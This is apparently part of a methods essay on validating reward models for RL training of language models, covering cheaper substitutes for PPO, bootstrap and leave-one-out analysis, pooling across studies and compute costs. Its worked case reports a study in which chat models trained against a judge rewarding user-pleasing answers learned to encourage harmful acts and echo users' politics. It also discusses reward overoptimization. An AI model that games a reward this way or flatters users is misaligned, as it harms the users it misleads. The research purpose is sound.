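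Low-rank training freezes the policy's weights and trains small matrices added to them. This saves memory because the optimizer no longer tracks billions of weights, and switching the matrices off recovers the starting policy needed for the KL penalty. It doesn't speed up response generation, which was the slowest step in the PPO timings given earlier. It may also limit how far the policy can move, which would hide overoptimization. Results can still vary widely between seeds, since Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured their large seed variation with low-rank training.

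The savings can be large when the runs are also short. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) used 99 low-rank runs in its main experiment. Together they generated 297,000 responses, fewer than one of Li and colleagues' full PPO runs generated. But runs of 3,000 responses can show only what happens early in training.

Training policies with DPO instead of PPO takes far less compute and avoids the tokenizer problem, but it barely tests a reward model's resistance to overoptimization. The results are strong evidence for developers who use reward models to label data and weaker evidence for those who run PPO.

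**Gold-reward simulations.** Using a gold reward model instead of human voters removes the cost of voting and lets researchers grade every checkpoint. But the mistakes in such a simulation may be unrealistic. Wen and colleagues made their reward models differ by flipping labels at random, whereas real reward models also make systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers. Their gold and proxy reward models also started from the same Llama model, so they probably shared mistakes that comparing them could not reveal.

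Best-of-n requires no training, which makes it the cheapest substitute, but it is also the most misleading one for a developer who plans to use PPO. Across the 17 reward models in *RewardBench 2*, best-of-n and PPO results have a correlation of 0.85, but the correlation is −0.54 among the 14 good ones and about −0.1 among the nine good same-lineage ones. Best-of-n can identify a ruined reward model, but here it could not rank the rest for PPO. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap within mathematics, where accuracy on the prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results and only 0.15 with PPO results.

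Best-of-n also needs a generator that isn't too strong for the task. When Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the reward models had little to choose between.

A researcher can check any substitute for full PPO by running PPO itself against a few of the reward models and reporting how well the two sets of results agree.

### Analysing and reporting the results

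The analysis should treat the reward model as the unit. A two-stage bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can do this. The researcher draws M reward models at random from the M in the study, allowing repeats, and then resamples each one's runs in the same way. Averaging each model's runs and calculating the correlation gives one simulated result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. If the reward models come in families, the first stage should draw whole families.

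Resampling only the runs shows only how much the correlation would change if someone retrained policies against the same reward models. Both intervals are worth reporting, with clear labels. With nine reward models, a bootstrap sample typically contains only about six different ones, so the interval from resampling reward models is rough and often too narrow. It also helps to report the lowest and highest correlations found by leaving out each reward model in turn. For the 17 reward models in *RewardBench 2*, this leave-one-out range is 0.21 to 0.77, which shows that the published correlation depends heavily on one of them.

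Researchers should fix the quality measure and the stopping rule before training starts. If they choose the measure after seeing the results, they are in effect choosing which method wins. Verma compared four ways of stabilising training. One of them, COMBO, led on validation accuracy at step 40 but came fourth on peak training reward within 100 steps, although it had not completed all 100.

Finally, a study should publish the score of every run, including failed ones, with its seed, settings, KL divergence and evaluation details. Evaluation details matter because the same checkpoint can get different scores. Verma reports two evaluations of one checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, that gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and could not say which was right.

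Run-level scores let other researchers pool studies. On Fisher's scale, each study gets a weight of n − 3, where n is its number of reward models. Five studies that each test nine reward models, with no overlap, have a combined weight of 30, the same as one study with 33. If the true correlation is 0.5, each study alone has 27% power, and together they have 85%. This assumes that the true correlation is the same in all five, which is doubtful if they use different policies or training methods. Including the same one or two reward models in every study would help show how much the laboratories' setups differ. If all five studies tested the same nine reward models, pooling would reduce training noise but leave only nine data points.

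### A worked case with 11 models

An April 2026 study by Eshuijs and colleagues shows both the value of these checks and how easily they can go wrong. It is structured like a validation study, except that it varies the policy and keeps the reward fixed. The researchers trained 11 chat models with GRPO in three simulated settings, with three seeds each. A judge model rewarded responses that would please the user, and half of the users wanted encouragement to do something harmful or agreement with their politics. The researchers measured how much more each model gave in to those users than to the others, then tested whether existing safety benchmarks had predicted this difference.

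One benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinions, and gives less sycophantic models higher scores. A negative correlation therefore means the benchmark correctly identified the safer models. The last column of the table is a new calculation using Fisher's method.

| Setting | Rank correlation | Bootstrap over seeds | Leave-one-out range | Interval for 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
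| Life-coaching chatbot | 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.60 | −0.36 to 0.77 |
| General advice | −0.87 | −0.87 to −0.45 | −0.94 to −0.86 | −0.97 to −0.56 |
| Political questions | −0.57 | −0.76 to −0.36 | −0.03 to 0.44 | −0.87 to 0.05 |

The bootstrap draws one seed for each model and always keeps all 11 models, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of models. In the life-coaching and political settings, its intervals exclude zero, but intervals that allow for a different set of models include zero. In the general-advice setting, the bootstrap shows that a study with one seed per model could have reported a correlation anywhere from −0.45 to −0.87. The correlation based on all three seeds is at the strong end of that range because averaging seeds reduces the noise that weakens single-seed correlations.

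For political questions, Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that removing a single model can eliminate or reverse the association, and they do not count it as robust. They are right to be cautious, but the printed range of leave-one-out correlations looks wrong. The 11 values should average close to the full correlation of −0.57, yet none is below −0.03. The ranges for model size and general capability on political questions have the same problem. The full correlations are 0.72 and 0.76, but the highest leave-one-out values are 0.56 and 0.49. The ranges and the full correlations probably come from different versions of the scores, which a reader could quickly check with a table of all 99 run-level scores.

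The general-advice result holds up in every check. But five of the 11 models belong to one family, Qwen1.5, so the true interval is probably wider than the one in the table.

### Who can afford this

Academic groups could fairly object that such standards would leave validation studies to a few rich companies. Some of these companies sell or release reward models, so they have an interest in the results. A requirement of 29 reward models, or of 44 runs for each of two reward models, would have ruled out every policy-training study in the earlier comparison table.

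However, much of the standard requires no extra training, including leave-one-out ranges, bootstrap intervals, run-level tables and choosing the quality measure in advance. Some groups also have enough compute for repeats. The 17 PPO runs that Malik and colleagues list took about 13,000 of their 55,000 GPU-hours, and ten repeats would have added 14% to the total.

Pooling also suits small research groups. Nine PPO runs at the same rate take about 6,900 GPU-hours, or $14,000 at $2 an hour. A journal or conference that accepted such a study as one contribution to a shared dataset would have no reason to require a significant result, as long as the study's conclusions didn't go beyond what its data could support.

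These replies don't help with fine comparisons. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points is expensive under any reporting rule, and pooling 88 runs across laboratories would add noise from differences between their setups. Most groups comparing good reward models of similar quality will have to report that they could not tell which was better.
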